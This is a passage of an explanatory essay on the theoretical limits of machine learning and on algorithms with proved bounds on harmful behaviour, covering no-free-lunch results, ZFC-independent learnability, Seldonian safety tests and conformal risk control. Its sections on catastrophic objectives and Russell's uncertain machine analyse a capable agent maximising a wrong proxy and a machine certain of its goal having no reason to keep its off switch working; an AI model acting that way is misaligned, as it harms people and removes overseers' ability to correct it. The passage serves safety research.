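Those two kinds can turn out in four ways, all consistent with what the learner has tasted. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in the last, so its average accuracy is 50%. This is true however the learner reached its prediction, so a method that follows the pattern in the data does no better on average than one that predicts the reverse.

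The general proof is the same. For any input outside the sample, half of the labellings that agree with the data give it one label and half give it the other. Every algorithm's accuracy on unseen inputs is therefore 50% when averaged over all possible labellings. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published results of this kind in the 1990s, under names including "no free lunch".

The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a worst-case version. Suppose there are 2m equally likely inputs and the sample has m examples. At least half of the inputs are then missing from the sample, and averaged over all labellings, the algorithm gets half of those wrong. Its average error is therefore at least 25%, so at least one labelling gives it an expected error that high, although a perfect classifier for that labelling exists. Since an error rate can't exceed 100%, the algorithm's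 error on that labelling is at least 12.5% for at least one sample in seven.

This explains why learning needs a finite VC dimension. A feasible set with VC dimension d contains a function for every labelling of some set of d inputs, so d/2 examples are too few to learn it reliably. If the VC dimension is infinite, no sample size is enough.

The averaged theorem treats all labellings as equally likely, which makes every unseen label as unpredictable as a coin flip. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Real labels also don't look like coin flips. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of standard data sets. They shortened most of the label files by far more than 100 bits, while the chance that a string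 of coin flips can be shortened by even 100 bits is below 2 in 10³⁰. Networks designed for photographs also did well on tabular data about subjects such as airline delays.

The worst-case theorem doesn't need such an average, but it does need many inputs of similar probability. If a few inputs make up most of the cases, a modest sample will cover them. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) works out how the theorem changes when the inputs are unevenly distributed.

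Compressible data don't fully answer the sceptic, though, because a labelling can be simple on every input seen so far and random on the rest. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that a preference for simple solutions is itself a substantive assumption about the world, and that what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. One could infer that the world is simple from the success of machine learning, but then one can't also use that simplicity to explain the success.

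Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that most learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a feasible set Θ. There is a proof that the sample maximiser does nearly as well as anything in Θ, but no such proof for a method that picks the *lowest* estimate. The proof doesn't show whether Θ contains anything good, so the developer has to judge that from outside knowledge. If that judgement is wrong, the developer can find out from held-out data.

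### Losses with no upper limit

Suppose a team watches a system handle 10,000 cases and records zero loss each time. They want a method that, for any distribution, gives an upper bound B on the true average loss with 95% confidence. Held-out data cannot help with this problem.

Suppose the method returns B as an upper bound on the average loss after seeing 10,000 zeros. A second system could lose 5,000 × (B + 1) in one case in 5,000 and nothing otherwise, so its average loss is B + 1. It has about a 13.5% chance of producing 10,000 zeros in a row, in which case the method returns B and is wrong. That is more than the 5% allowed, so no finite B works. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the loss can always be made rarer and larger.

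Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved the general theorem in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that if an interval contains the true mean with 95% probability for every distribution that has a finite mean, then it contains any chosen number with at least 95% probability. The proof mixes a tiny chance of an extreme value into the distribution, which moves the mean to the chosen number while hardly changing what a sample looks like.

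Nothing in the argument has to be infinite. The second system has only two possible losses, and *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) points out that a simple simulated process with finitely many states can behave this way. The problem is that nobody knows how large the largest loss is. If the team knew that no single loss could exceed M, their 10,000 zeros would show, with 95% confidence, that the average was at most 0.0003M. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of 0.012M because it ignores how little the losses varied. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) shows that one of the better methods for bounded scores, Gaffke's interval, is about as narrow as any valid interval can be once the sample is large.

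Many objectives are bounded. Accuracy, for example, is always between 0 and 1. The loss in next-word prediction has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual next word a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Developers can impose a limit by mixing 1% of a uniform guess into every prediction. With 100,000 possible words, each word then has a probability of at least one in ten million, so the loss on a word is at most about 16.1. The mixing raises the loss on any word by at most about 0.01.

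A guarantee is harder to obtain when the loss is money or injuries. One can count every loss above M as M, but the resulting guarantee doesn't limit how far the real losses can exceed M.

The impossibility is also one-sided, because data can prove that a system with uncapped losses is dangerous even though they can't prove that it is safe. If losses are never negative, a loss drawn at random exceeds 20 times the average at most 5% of the time. A single observed loss of a million dollars therefore shows with 95% confidence that the average is at least $50,000. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) studies tests for means that assume only non-negative values and allow infinite variance.

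### A learning problem that set theory cannot settle

For classification, the VC dimension determines exactly which feasible sets are learnable. In *On a learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017) proved that no similar quantity, at least of the usual kind, exists for Vapnik's more general problem, though researchers had hoped to find one. ZFC is the standard list of axioms from which mathematicians derive nearly everything else.

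Their problem, "estimating the maximum", is motivated by a website that can show one advertisement to its next visitor. Each advertisement appeals to a known set of people, but the site doesn't know how likely each person is to visit and has only a sample of past visitors. *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms* (Taylor, 2019) gives a small example in which the first advertisement appeals to visitors 1 and 4, the second to visitors 2, 3 and 4, and the third to visitors 2 and 3. The obvious method is to choose the one that would have appealed to the most past visitors. With a limited number of advertisements, this works for the reasons given in the previous section.

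The abstract version replaces the visitors with the points between 0 and 1 and has an advertisement for every finite set of points. The unknown distribution puts all its probability on a countable collection of points, one that could be written as a list. The learner must return a finite set that probably contains the next visitor. If a million visitors are equally likely and the learner has seen 100 of them, a set containing only those 100 will nearly always miss the next one, so the learner has to add unseen points, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

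If the visitors had whole-number IDs, this would be easy, because the learner could return every number up to the largest one seen. The next visitor is equally likely to hold any rank among all m + 1 visitors, so the chance that its ID is larger than all the earlier ones is at most 1/(m + 1). After 99 visitors, the expected chance of a miss is at most 1%, and the learner does this without estimating the distribution.

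But the points between 0 and 1 can't be numbered in this way. Ben-David and colleagues turn the question into a game. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends Bob some of them, and Bob must reply with a finite set that contains all of Alice's. The class is learnable exactly when they have a strategy that never requires Alice to send more than some fixed number of points. If the points are whole numbers, she only needs to send the largest.

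Suppose the points between 0 and 1 form the smallest kind of uncountable set. One can then order them so that each point has only countably many predecessors, and give each point p a numbered list of its predecessors. From any three points, Alice keeps p, the last in the order, and q, whichever of the other two comes later on p's list. Bob takes p and everything on its list up to q. This set is finite and includes the point Alice dropped. By repeating this, Alice can shrink any finite set to two points.

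Alice needs one more point for each larger size of infinity. The class is therefore learnable if the interval's size is the first uncountable one or can be reached from it in finitely many steps up, and not learnable otherwise. Gödel and Cohen showed that the ZFC axioms leave the interval's size open. It could be the first uncountable size (the continuum hypothesis), or it could be larger than every size reachable in finitely many steps. So the axioms can neither prove nor refute that the class is learnable.

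This also rules out an equivalent of the VC dimension. Whether a feasible set shatters a given number of points is a question about finitely many points at a time, and the answer to such a question does not depend on what size one assumes the interval has.

Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, accepted the mathematics but doubted that it describes learning. The orderings exist by the axiom of choice, which gives no way to construct them. Hart therefore required Alice's rule to be Borel measurable, a mild condition that any rule one could program would meet, and showed that no such rule works, whatever the cardinality of the interval.

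If the rule is continuous, it can't switch abruptly between dropping, say, the largest point and dropping the smallest, so it always drops the point in the same position. Alice could then slide that point along a stretch of the interval without changing her message, and Bob would need infinitely many points to cover all the possibilities. A Borel rule is continuous on enough of the space for a similar argument to work. Hart concluded that the original paper should have said "EMX-learning is impossible" (EMX stands for "estimating the maximum"). *A learning problem whose consistency is equivalent to the non-existence of real-valued measurable cardinals* (2020) extended the argument to Lebesgue measurable rules, a wider class.

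Learning theory usually has to assume measurability for "the probability that the learner fails" to be defined. Ben-David and colleagues avoid this assumption by allowing only distributions on countably many points, where every set has a probability. Their theorem holds, but its "learner" can be any function, including ones no computer could run. They acknowledge that the case may not arise in practice. A real website has finitely many possible visitor IDs, so the undecidability disappears. The result matters mainly to people looking for a single theory of what can be learned.

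### Requirements that must hold on every case

So far the objective has been an average. Developers also want requirements that hold without exception, such as that a credit model's answer must never change when only the applicant's gender changes. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) shows that such requirements can make learning arbitrarily slow, even when uniform convergence holds.

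In their example, the learner has to choose a single number θ. It must make θ as close to 1 as possible, by minimising (θ − 1)², while keeping θ no greater than any x that can occur. The values of x lie between 0 and 1 and can be as close to 0 as you like, so the right answer is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. A learner with N examples can apply the constraint only to those examples, so it returns the smallest x in its sample. Its loss is below 1 only because its θ is greater than some values of x that it hasn't seen, which breaks the constraint.

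How quickly the error shrinks depends on how often x comes near 0. If x is uniform, the smallest of N examples is typically about 1/N. If instead the chance that x falls below t is e^(1 − 1/t), the learner needs about 8,000 examples to see one value below 0.1, and about 180 million to see one below 0.05. The error then shrinks like 1/log N. Other distributions make it shrink even more slowly, so no rate holds for all of them.

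Uniform convergence holds here but doesn't help. The loss (θ − 1)² doesn't involve x, and the average of θ − x converges at the usual 1/√N rate for every θ at once. The learner's θ also satisfies the rule on nearly all new cases, since the chance that the next x is smaller than the previous N is at most 1/(N + 1). But its loss doesn't converge at a fixed rate, because the best θ depends entirely on cases that almost never happen.

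Boero and colleagues explain this with multipliers, which are penalties for each unit by which the learner breaks the rule on a given case. A case needs a large multiplier when it strongly affects the solution but rarely occurs. In the example, the solution depends entirely on x = 0, which has probability zero, so the multiplier there is infinite. They therefore cap every multiplier at some number γ, and prove that uniform convergence is then enough to estimate the value of the capped problem, with an error that grows in proportion to γ.

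Capping the multipliers is equivalent to letting the learner break the rule wherever obeying it would worsen the objective too much, so it doesn't solve the problem when the rule allows no exceptions. With x uniform and γ = 18, the capped solution is θ = 0.1 however much data there is, and it breaks the rule in 10% of cases. Raising γ to 198 reduces this to 1% but multiplies the error bound by 11.

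The capped method can still improve a model's worst cases. Boero and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a team of AI agents would solve a programming task, using tasks from two sources, one of which supplied far fewer examples. Compared with ordinary training, the capped method raised accuracy on the rarer source by 10.0% and lowered it on the common one by 0.7%. The average loss on the common source rose by 41.1%, apparently mostly because the model became less confident about answers it already got right.

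### When maximising a fixed objective ends in catastrophe

The results above assume that the designer has specified the right objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when the objective is wrong and a very capable agent maximises it. The paper calls an objective consequentialist if it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

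The definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. The first is the value of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. For example, a robot controlled by a random neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value of expertly maximising a score unrelated to what people want. This is much worse, because the agent rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal. A catastrophe is an expected value below some threshold V between the two.

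The designer supplies a proxy reward in advance, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues prove that, to stay above V, the proxy must carry at least

(1/p) · [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome named in advance (the highest such chance, if outcomes differ), and b is slightly above the value of maximising an unrelated score. The bound is large when p and b are both small.

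A toy version of the problem shows where the two factors come from. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, worth 1, and the rest are worth 0. Divide the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, but the agent finds out and picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. For this choice to be safe even half the time, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in about half of all the groups. That takes about 9 bits per group, or 9 million bits in total.

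Nine million bits is about a megabyte, and developers routinely collect more feedback than that. Marklund and colleagues think the real figures are far larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured either quantity, so although the theorem establishes how the requirement grows, its size is still a matter of judgement.

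The least realistic condition is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned one blackout is bad would then learn nothing about another blackout that lasts a minute longer. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known clusters that share a reward. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the chance of reaching a cluster. They argue that p stays small because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

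That seems doubtful for broad clusters. "The grid stays up and nobody gets hurt" covers a vast number of detailed histories, and a capable agent could reach one of them in almost any environment. If the true reward were constant across such a cluster, p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to a few bits. So the argument depends on how finely human preferences divide the world, which the theorem has to assume.

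A second condition is that what people want is independent of what is attainable. But people evolved on Earth and want things that Earth provides. The same three researchers give the example of oxygen in a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). That paper replaces the first reference point with the value of deploying no agent at all.

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment and maximises the proxy perfectly. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed weights, which may not be maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such systems are safe.

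Their last theorem concerns weaker agents. The agent starts from a probability distribution over harmless, uninformed policies and shifts probability towards those with a higher proxy reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting point. This multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λs), where s is its expected proxy reward and λ sets the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If s lies between −1 and 1 and λ is 1, no policy can become more than about 7.4 times as likely as it was. A disastrous plan that a random policy would hit upon once in a billion tries therefore remains very unlikely, whereas a perfect maximiser would choose it every time if it scored highest.

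Even a crude proxy can favour the better of the ordinary policies. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero do better than the uninformed starting point, as long as the starting policies aren't all equally good. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, guarantees that a suitable λ exists but gives no way to find it, and the improvement may be tiny.

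### A machine that stays uncertain about its objective

Limiting an agent's capability also limits its usefulness. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell instead proposed that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences. He proposed that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are and treat human behaviour as evidence about them.

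The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Proposing the plan and letting the user veto it raises the average to 9, because the user would block the plan if it were harmful. If the machine were certain that the plan was worth 10, a veto could only do harm, and the machine would have no reason to leave its off switch working.

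This depends on users knowing what is good for them. If the user makes the wrong decision a fraction p of the time, asking is worth 9 − 14p, so it beats acting at once only when p is below about 36%. It also depends on the machine's list of things people might want including what they do want. Otherwise, more evidence can make the machine confident of something false, and it will then stop asking. Somebody has to write that list, along with a model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, so part of the original specification problem remains.

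The catastrophe theorem doesn't apply to such a machine, because the theorem assumes a proxy fixed in advance. In the toy version, most of the 9 million bits concern groups of outcomes that turn out to be unattainable. An agent that first learned which group was attainable, and then asked about that group, would need only about 9 bits. Marklund and colleagues list this kind of continual updating as a possible remedy, but they haven't proved when it works. The designer would still have to recognise a safe outcome from the agent's description, which would be hard if the description ran to terabytes.

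## Learning algorithms with a proved limit on bad behaviour

Because the objective may be wrong, a more modest approach is to limit particular kinds of harm. For each harm the user names, a behavioural constraint g measures how bad a solution θ is, and the solution is acceptable when g(θ) ≤ 0. For example, if at most 5% of a system's outputs may be harmful, g(θ) is the true rate of harmful outputs minus 0.05. As with f, an algorithm can only estimate this rate.

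### What users need to know for the older remedies

In the standard approach, the user can influence behaviour only by changing Θ or f. Thomas and colleagues review the usual ways of doing this. Most require the user to already know things about the distribution that the data were supposed to reveal.

A hard constraint removes the unacceptable solutions from Θ. This works when somebody can identify them, as control engineers sometimes can for a machine with known unsafe states. In the résumé example, where a straight line predicts applicants' aptitude, suppose the two groups' mean errors may differ by at most 0.1. The acceptable lines then have slopes between 0.95 and 1.05, but finding this range requires knowing that the groups' average aptitudes are 2 points apart. If they were 4 points apart, the range would be 0.975 to 1.025. For a robot controlled by a neural network, nobody can list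 the weight settings that would never make it injure someone.

A penalty, or soft constraint, leaves Θ unchanged and subtracts λ times the amount of bad behaviour from f. The user has to choose the weight λ. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) notes that the classical guarantees cover only the combined score. A solution can do well on that score, in theory and in practice, and still violate the requirement that the penalty represents.

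Chance constraints, which date from the 1950s, limit the probability that a solution θ causes harm in a random situation W. The user requires Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where g(θ, W) is positive when θ causes harm. In the basic version, the user has to know the distribution of W. For example, someone who knows the distribution of rainfall can choose a reservoir level that overflows in at most 1% of years. Later versions need only a set of possible distributions, or samples of W, but they mostly assume a convex problem, and training a neural network is not convex. Thomas and colleagues know of no version that handles the résumé example.

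Robust optimisation looks for a solution that does reasonably well in every environment on a list. The user has to supply a list that is short but still includes the real environment, since a long list usually leads to a solution that performs poorly everywhere. Related "risk-sensitive" methods penalise variable results or unusually bad ones. These require less knowledge from the user, but their definition of bad behaviour is fixed, so a user can't apply them to something else, such as the difference between two groups.

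### Choosing λ for the résumé example

The résumé example is simple enough to calculate the effect of λ exactly. For a line through the origin with slope s, the mean squared error is 3s² − 4s + 2, and the gap between the groups' mean errors is 2(1 − s) for slopes up to 1. Minimising the squared error plus λ times the gap gives

s = 2/3 + λ/3, with a gap of (2/3)(1 − λ),

until λ reaches 1 and the gap disappears. A gap of 0.1 therefore takes λ = 0.85. The mean squared error is then about 0.91, up from 0.67 without the penalty.

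The published values of λ are different. For a gap of 0.1, the 2017 paper by Thomas and colleagues gives about 4.9 in the text but 4.0 in the figure caption. The 2019 version gives 4.9 in both places. Neither value fits the penalty as printed. A penalty on the *square* of the gap would need λ = 4.25, so perhaps the researchers used that penalty instead. Someone who put 4.9 into the printed formula would get a gap of zero and a mean squared error of 1.0, losing accuracy to meet a stricter limit than they wanted. Using half the right value would give a gap of 0.38.

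The right λ also changes with facts the user doesn't know. If the noise in the résumés had a variance of 2 instead of 1, λ would have to be 1.8, and with a variance of ½, 0.375. Measuring aptitude on a scale with ten times as many points would multiply λ by ten. Thomas and colleagues argue that users should specify the limit itself. An employer can judge whether a difference of 0.1 points of aptitude is acceptable, but would find it hard to choose λ.

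Even a very large λ gives no guarantee, because it only controls the gap in the sample. When the gap in a sample of 1,000 applicants is exactly zero, the true gap is typically about 0.06 and exceeds 0.1 in about 11% of samples. With 100 applicants, it exceeds 0.1 about 60% of the time.

### Putting the limit on the algorithm

Thomas and colleagues propose moving the constraint from the solution to the algorithm. The designer looks for

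a* ∈ arg max f(a), over all a in A, subject to Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here A is a set of learning algorithms, and f(a) is a score for the whole algorithm a, such as the average quality of the solutions it returns. If there are several constraints, each has its own g and δ. The researchers call this a Seldonian optimisation problem, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels who makes probabilistic predictions. Finding the best algorithm is generally intractable, so they call any algorithm Seldonian if it meets the constraints, regardless of how good its solutions are otherwise.

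The designer has to make the guarantee hold before knowing which harm the user will name. The user then supplies g and δ. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, an overview for non-specialists by the same group, describes two ways for the user to specify the harm. In one, the user types a formula, such as a limit of 0.1 on the difference between the false negative rates for men and women. In the other, the user marks the bad outcomes in records of what happened. For example, a doctor can recognise a dangerous blood sugar reading without knowing which insulin pump settings would cause it.

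The Seldonian constraint involves two probabilities, as Valiant's definition does. Suppose g(θ) ≤ 0 means that a classifier calls a malignant tumour benign at most 0.1% of the time, and δ is 5%. The 0.1% limits one classifier's error rate, and the 5% limits how often the algorithm returns a classifier that exceeds it. A chance constraint limits only the first probability, and the user has to know which solutions satisfy it. The Seldonian constraint limits the second, and an algorithm can satisfy it using only data.

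Once training is over, the classifier either meets the 0.1% limit or doesn't. Even with the 95% guarantee, the share of returned solutions that are acceptable can be well below 95%. Suppose 1,000 teams use such an algorithm, which tests a candidate solution and either returns it or refuses. For 900 teams the candidate is unacceptable, and 5% of these candidates, or 45, pass the test. For the other 100 the candidate is acceptable, and 80 pass. The guarantee holds, but 45 of the 125 solutions returned, or 36%, are unacceptable. This is an extreme case, but it shows why good candidates matter as well as a valid test.

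### The safety test

The algorithms that Thomas and colleagues built have a simple structure:

1. Split the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂. Their regression algorithm puts 20% in D₁ and 80% in D₂.
2. Use D₁ to choose one candidate solution that scores well on the objective and looks likely to pass the test.
3. Use D₂ to compute an upper bound on g for the candidate that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
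4. If the bound is zero or less, return the candidate. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The proof has two cases. If the candidate is acceptable, returning it and refusing it both satisfy the constraint. If it is unacceptable, the algorithm returns it only when the upper bound is too low, which happens with probability at most δ. Because D₂ is held-out data, Hoeffding's inequality can supply the bound, whatever the size of Θ.

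Suppose the limit on harm is 5%, δ is 0.05, and the candidate causes harm in 3% of m test cases. Only an upper bound is needed, so the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

| Test cases | Harm observed | Margin | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 3.9 points | 6.9% | No solution found |
| 5,000 | 3% | 1.7 points | 4.7% | Candidate returned |

This candidate needs a test set of at least 3,745 cases to pass. Even with 5,000, a candidate whose true harm rate is 3% would fail about 13% of the time, because its observed rate would sometimes be too high. The second step therefore looks for a candidate that is likely to pass. When predicting the test result, the regression algorithm widens the margin because the score on D₁ is probably too optimistic.

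Hoeffding's inequality makes the test much stricter than it needs to be. With 5,000 cases, a candidate with a harm rate just over 5% would pass less than once in ten million attempts, though δ allows one in twenty. When each case is either harmful or not, the binomial distribution gives an exact bound. For 30 harmful cases in 1,000, that bound is about 4.1%, below the 5% limit, so the smaller test set would have been enough.

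The résumé example is harder. The algorithm pairs applicants from group A with applicants from group B, subtracts their prediction errors, and bounds the average difference from both sides, using δ/2 for each. With 1,000 applicants, the test has 400 pairs. For a line with slope near 1, Student's t-test, an approximate method, gives a margin of about 0.14, so the algorithm can't confirm that the gap is below 0.1. It would need at least 1,900 applicants to do so. With Hoeffding's inequality, it would need about 266,000, assuming that aptitudes and predictions all lie between −3 and 3. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the strict version tends to need too much data to be practical, and they call the t-test version "quasi-Seldonian" because its guarantee holds only approximately.

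An algorithm that always returns "no solution found" satisfies every constraint, so f(a) has to give refusals a low value. But refusing is sometimes correct. In the résumé example, a user might want the two groups to have both similar average predictions and similar average errors. No line can satisfy both constraints, because the two differences, 2s and 2s − 2, are always 2 apart.

### Constraints on averages and dual variables

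Another line of research applies the constraint during training and studies how well it carries over to new data. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extend the PAC definition to this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned solution must come within ε of the best acceptable value of the objective and exceed each limit by at most ε. They prove that the obvious method, maximising f̂ over the solutions that meet the limits on the sample, needs on the order of (d + log 1/δ)/ε² examples from each distribution involved, where d is the VC dimension. Learning without constraints has the same rate.

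The theorem's guarantee on the objective is too optimistic. The 2021 paper by Chamon and colleagues has a counterexample with only two solutions. The better one meets two limits exactly, and whenever sampling error moves one of its estimates below the limit, it moves the other above. The obvious method therefore rejects the better solution with probability 1 at every sample size, and returns the other, which has twice the loss. Allowing a small tolerance on the limits that shrinks as the data grow would avoid this.

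The guarantee still allows the solution to exceed the constraints by up to ε, which depends on the size of Θ. Suppose a solution chosen from a million causes harm in 3% of the 5,000 cases used to choose it. Uniform convergence then gives an upper bound of 7.1% on its true rate. If the 3% had been measured on 5,000 held-out cases, the bound would be 4.7%. For a large network, the bound from the training data would usually be useless. But the constrained method returns a solution whenever one meets the limits on the sample, and it uses all the data for training.

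This approach also deals with the problem of choosing λ. Each constraint gets its own weight, called a dual variable or multiplier, and the algorithm adjusts it as it goes. In the résumé example with a limit of 0.1, the rule is

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (gap − 0.1)),

where η is a step size. The weight goes up when the gap is too large and comes down when there is room to spare. Starting from λ = 0 with η = 1, and using the true gap at each step, λ goes through 0.567, 0.756, 0.819 and 0.840 on its way to 0.85. The user only has to supply the 0.1.

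With neural networks, there may be no λ that works. Suppose there are only three solutions. The first is worth 10 and causes harm in 10% of cases, the second is worth 3 and causes harm in 4%, and the third is worth nothing and causes no harm. With a limit of 5%, the second is the best choice. But if the score subtracts λ for each percentage point of harm, the second solution never has the highest score. At λ = 1, for example, the scores are 0, −1 and 0. The multiplier λ will go up and down around 1, and the algorithm will keep switching between the first solution, which exceeds the limit, and the third, which is worthless.

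Chamon and Ribeiro prove that this matters less when Θ is rich. A flexible network can come close to a half-and-half blend of the harmful solution and the worthless one. If the losses are convex, that blend is worth at least 5 and causes at most 5% harm, which is better than the solution the algorithm missed. Their theorem leaves a fixed shortfall in the objective, which is smaller for more flexible networks and larger for constraints that are harder to meet. It assumes that training finds nearly the best weights whatever the multipliers are. In their experiments, they updated the multipliers after every pass through the data to save time, and they acknowledge that their convergence theorem doesn't cover this version.

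Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, remove the fixed shortfall by adding a penalty on the square of any excess over the limit. In the example with three solutions, the harmful one exceeds the limit by 5 points. Subtracting the square of that excess from its value gives 10 − 25 = −15, so the solution worth 3 scores highest. They prove that, with high probability, the true value of each constraint exceeds its limit by no more than the uniform convergence margin, and that the objective approaches the best acceptable value as data accumulate. The proof assumes smooth losses and training that finds the best solution for each setting of the multipliers. In a small test on criminal records, the multipliers settled instead of oscillating.

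### Conformal methods

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, gives a weaker guarantee but needs less data. It requires an adjustable setting, and making that setting more cautious must never increase the loss on any case. For example, a program might send a scan to a radiologist whenever its suspicion score reaches some threshold. Lowering the threshold never causes the program to miss more tumours.

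Suppose the limit on missed tumours is 5% and there are 1,000 calibration scans, all showing tumours. The method picks the highest threshold at which (misses + 1)/1,001 is at most 0.05, which allows up to 49 misses. The added 1 counts the next scan as a miss, in case it is one. A safety test of one threshold fixed in advance would allow up to 11 misses using Hoeffding's inequality, or 38 using the exact calculation.

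The method can allow 49 because it guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 5% *on average over calibration sets*. For almost half of calibration sets, the chosen threshold has a true miss rate above 5%. The rate exceeds 6% in about 8% of cases and 7% in less than 1%. A company that recalibrates its program every week might be happy with this, but a hospital that calibrates once and uses the result for years should probably prefer the safety test.

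Many losses can rise as well as fall as the setting becomes more cautious. If a chatbot deletes the claims it is least sure of, the proportion of false claims among the rest can go up, because a deleted claim may have been true. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such losses by starting from the most cautious setting and stopping before the first one that fails. The guarantee then has an extra term, which is larger when replacing a single calibration case would change the chosen setting a lot.

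Their main subject is how far a new policy may depart from an old one that is known to be safe. Let π₀(a|x) be the probability that the safe policy takes action a in situation x, and π(a|x) the probability under the new policy. They combine the two by making the probability of each action proportional to

min( π(a|x), β · π₀(a|x) ).

As β increases, the result changes from the safe policy to the new one. The question is how large β can be.

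Suppose a medical assistant can answer a question or refer it to a doctor. The safe policy answers 2% of the time, and the new one would answer 80% of the time. In 1,000 records from the safe policy, there are 20 answers, one of which did harm, and none of the referrals did harm. The new policy would answer 40 times as often, so the harmful record gets a weight of 40. The method also assumes that the next case will be harmful and have the largest possible weight, which is also 40. Harmful cases then make up 80 of a total weight of 1,040, so the estimated harm is 7.7%, which is over a limit of 5%. Lowering β to about 10.5 makes the assistant answer 51% of the time, and the estimate falls to 5%.

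Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where α is the limit and B the largest possible loss. The symbol ε here measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one record were swapped for another. In the example ε is large, because without the single harmful record the new policy would have passed in full. The bound comes out above 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With 100 times as many records in the same proportions, the estimated harm of the new policy is 4.04%. It passes outright, no single record could change that, and the guarantee is simply 5%.

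The proof also assumes exact weights. After several rounds of improvement, these require too much computation, so the method approximates them in practice. But it needs only data from the old policy, so nobody has to try out the new one first to see how much harm it does.

For a limit of 5% and δ = 0.05, the guarantees compare as follows.

| Method | What the proof guarantees | Main requirements |
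|---|---|---|
| Held-out safety test | For at least 95% of data sets, either the true rate is at most 5% or there is no solution | Something safe to do after a refusal |
| Constrained learning | For about 95% of data sets, the true rate is at most 5% plus a margin that grows with the richness of Θ | Uniform convergence, and training that finds nearly the best solution |
| Conformal risk control | The rate is at most 5% on average over calibration sets | A setting that can only reduce the loss |
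| Conformal policy control | The rate is at most 5% plus a stability term, on average over calibration sets and situations | A policy already known to be safe |

None of these guarantees applies to each individual case. A system could meet a 5% limit on the share of users it harms and still harm every member of a group that makes up 4% of users, unless somebody adds a constraint for that group.

### Objections and replies

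All four guarantees apply only to the distribution that produced the data. In the worked example the upper bound was 4.7%, so a change in the cases that raised harm by half a percentage point could push it over the limit. A developer can prepare for this by testing against a lower limit, such as 4%, but has to guess how large the change will be. Conformal policy control accounts for the new policy choosing different actions, because the probabilities of those actions are known, but not for changes in the situations that arise. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for those changes and recalibrating when they happen.

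When a candidate fails, people also tend to adjust something and run the test again on the same cases. If 20 unacceptable candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Dividing δ by the number of attempts corrects for this. For 20 attempts and 5,000 cases, the margin grows from 1.7 to 2.4 points, so a candidate with 3% observed harm now fails, and it would need about 7,500 cases to pass. That is a fairly modest increase, but the correction works only if the developer learns nothing from each attempt except that it failed. A developer who looks at which cases went wrong and fixes those has begun training on the test data, and needs a fresh set.

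A more basic objection is that the algorithms prevent only the harms that somebody names. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this. In their simulated insulin trials, the algorithm kept low blood sugar from becoming more common but often increased the time spent with high blood sugar, which nobody had told it to limit. Once somebody has thought of a harm, adding a constraint for it widens the margin only a little. With 5,000 cases and a total failure probability of 5%, going from one harm to 100 widens the margin from 1.7 to 2.8 points. Letting users mark bad outcomes in records also helps a bit, because they don't have to define the harm in advance, but the harm still has to show up in the records and someone has to notice it.

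The approximate tests are least reliable for rare harms. Student's t-test estimates the margin from how much the results vary. If a candidate causes no harm in 100 test cases, the results don't vary, so the upper bound is zero. With a limit of 1%, a candidate whose true harm rate is 1.1% would pass this way about a third of the time, although δ is supposed to limit the chance of this to 5%. Thomas and colleagues defend such tests on the grounds that medical researchers rely on them. The approximation is good for common harms and large samples, but there is little reason to use the t-test for yes-or-no harms, because the exact binomial calculation is just as easy and gives an upper bound of about 3% in this case.

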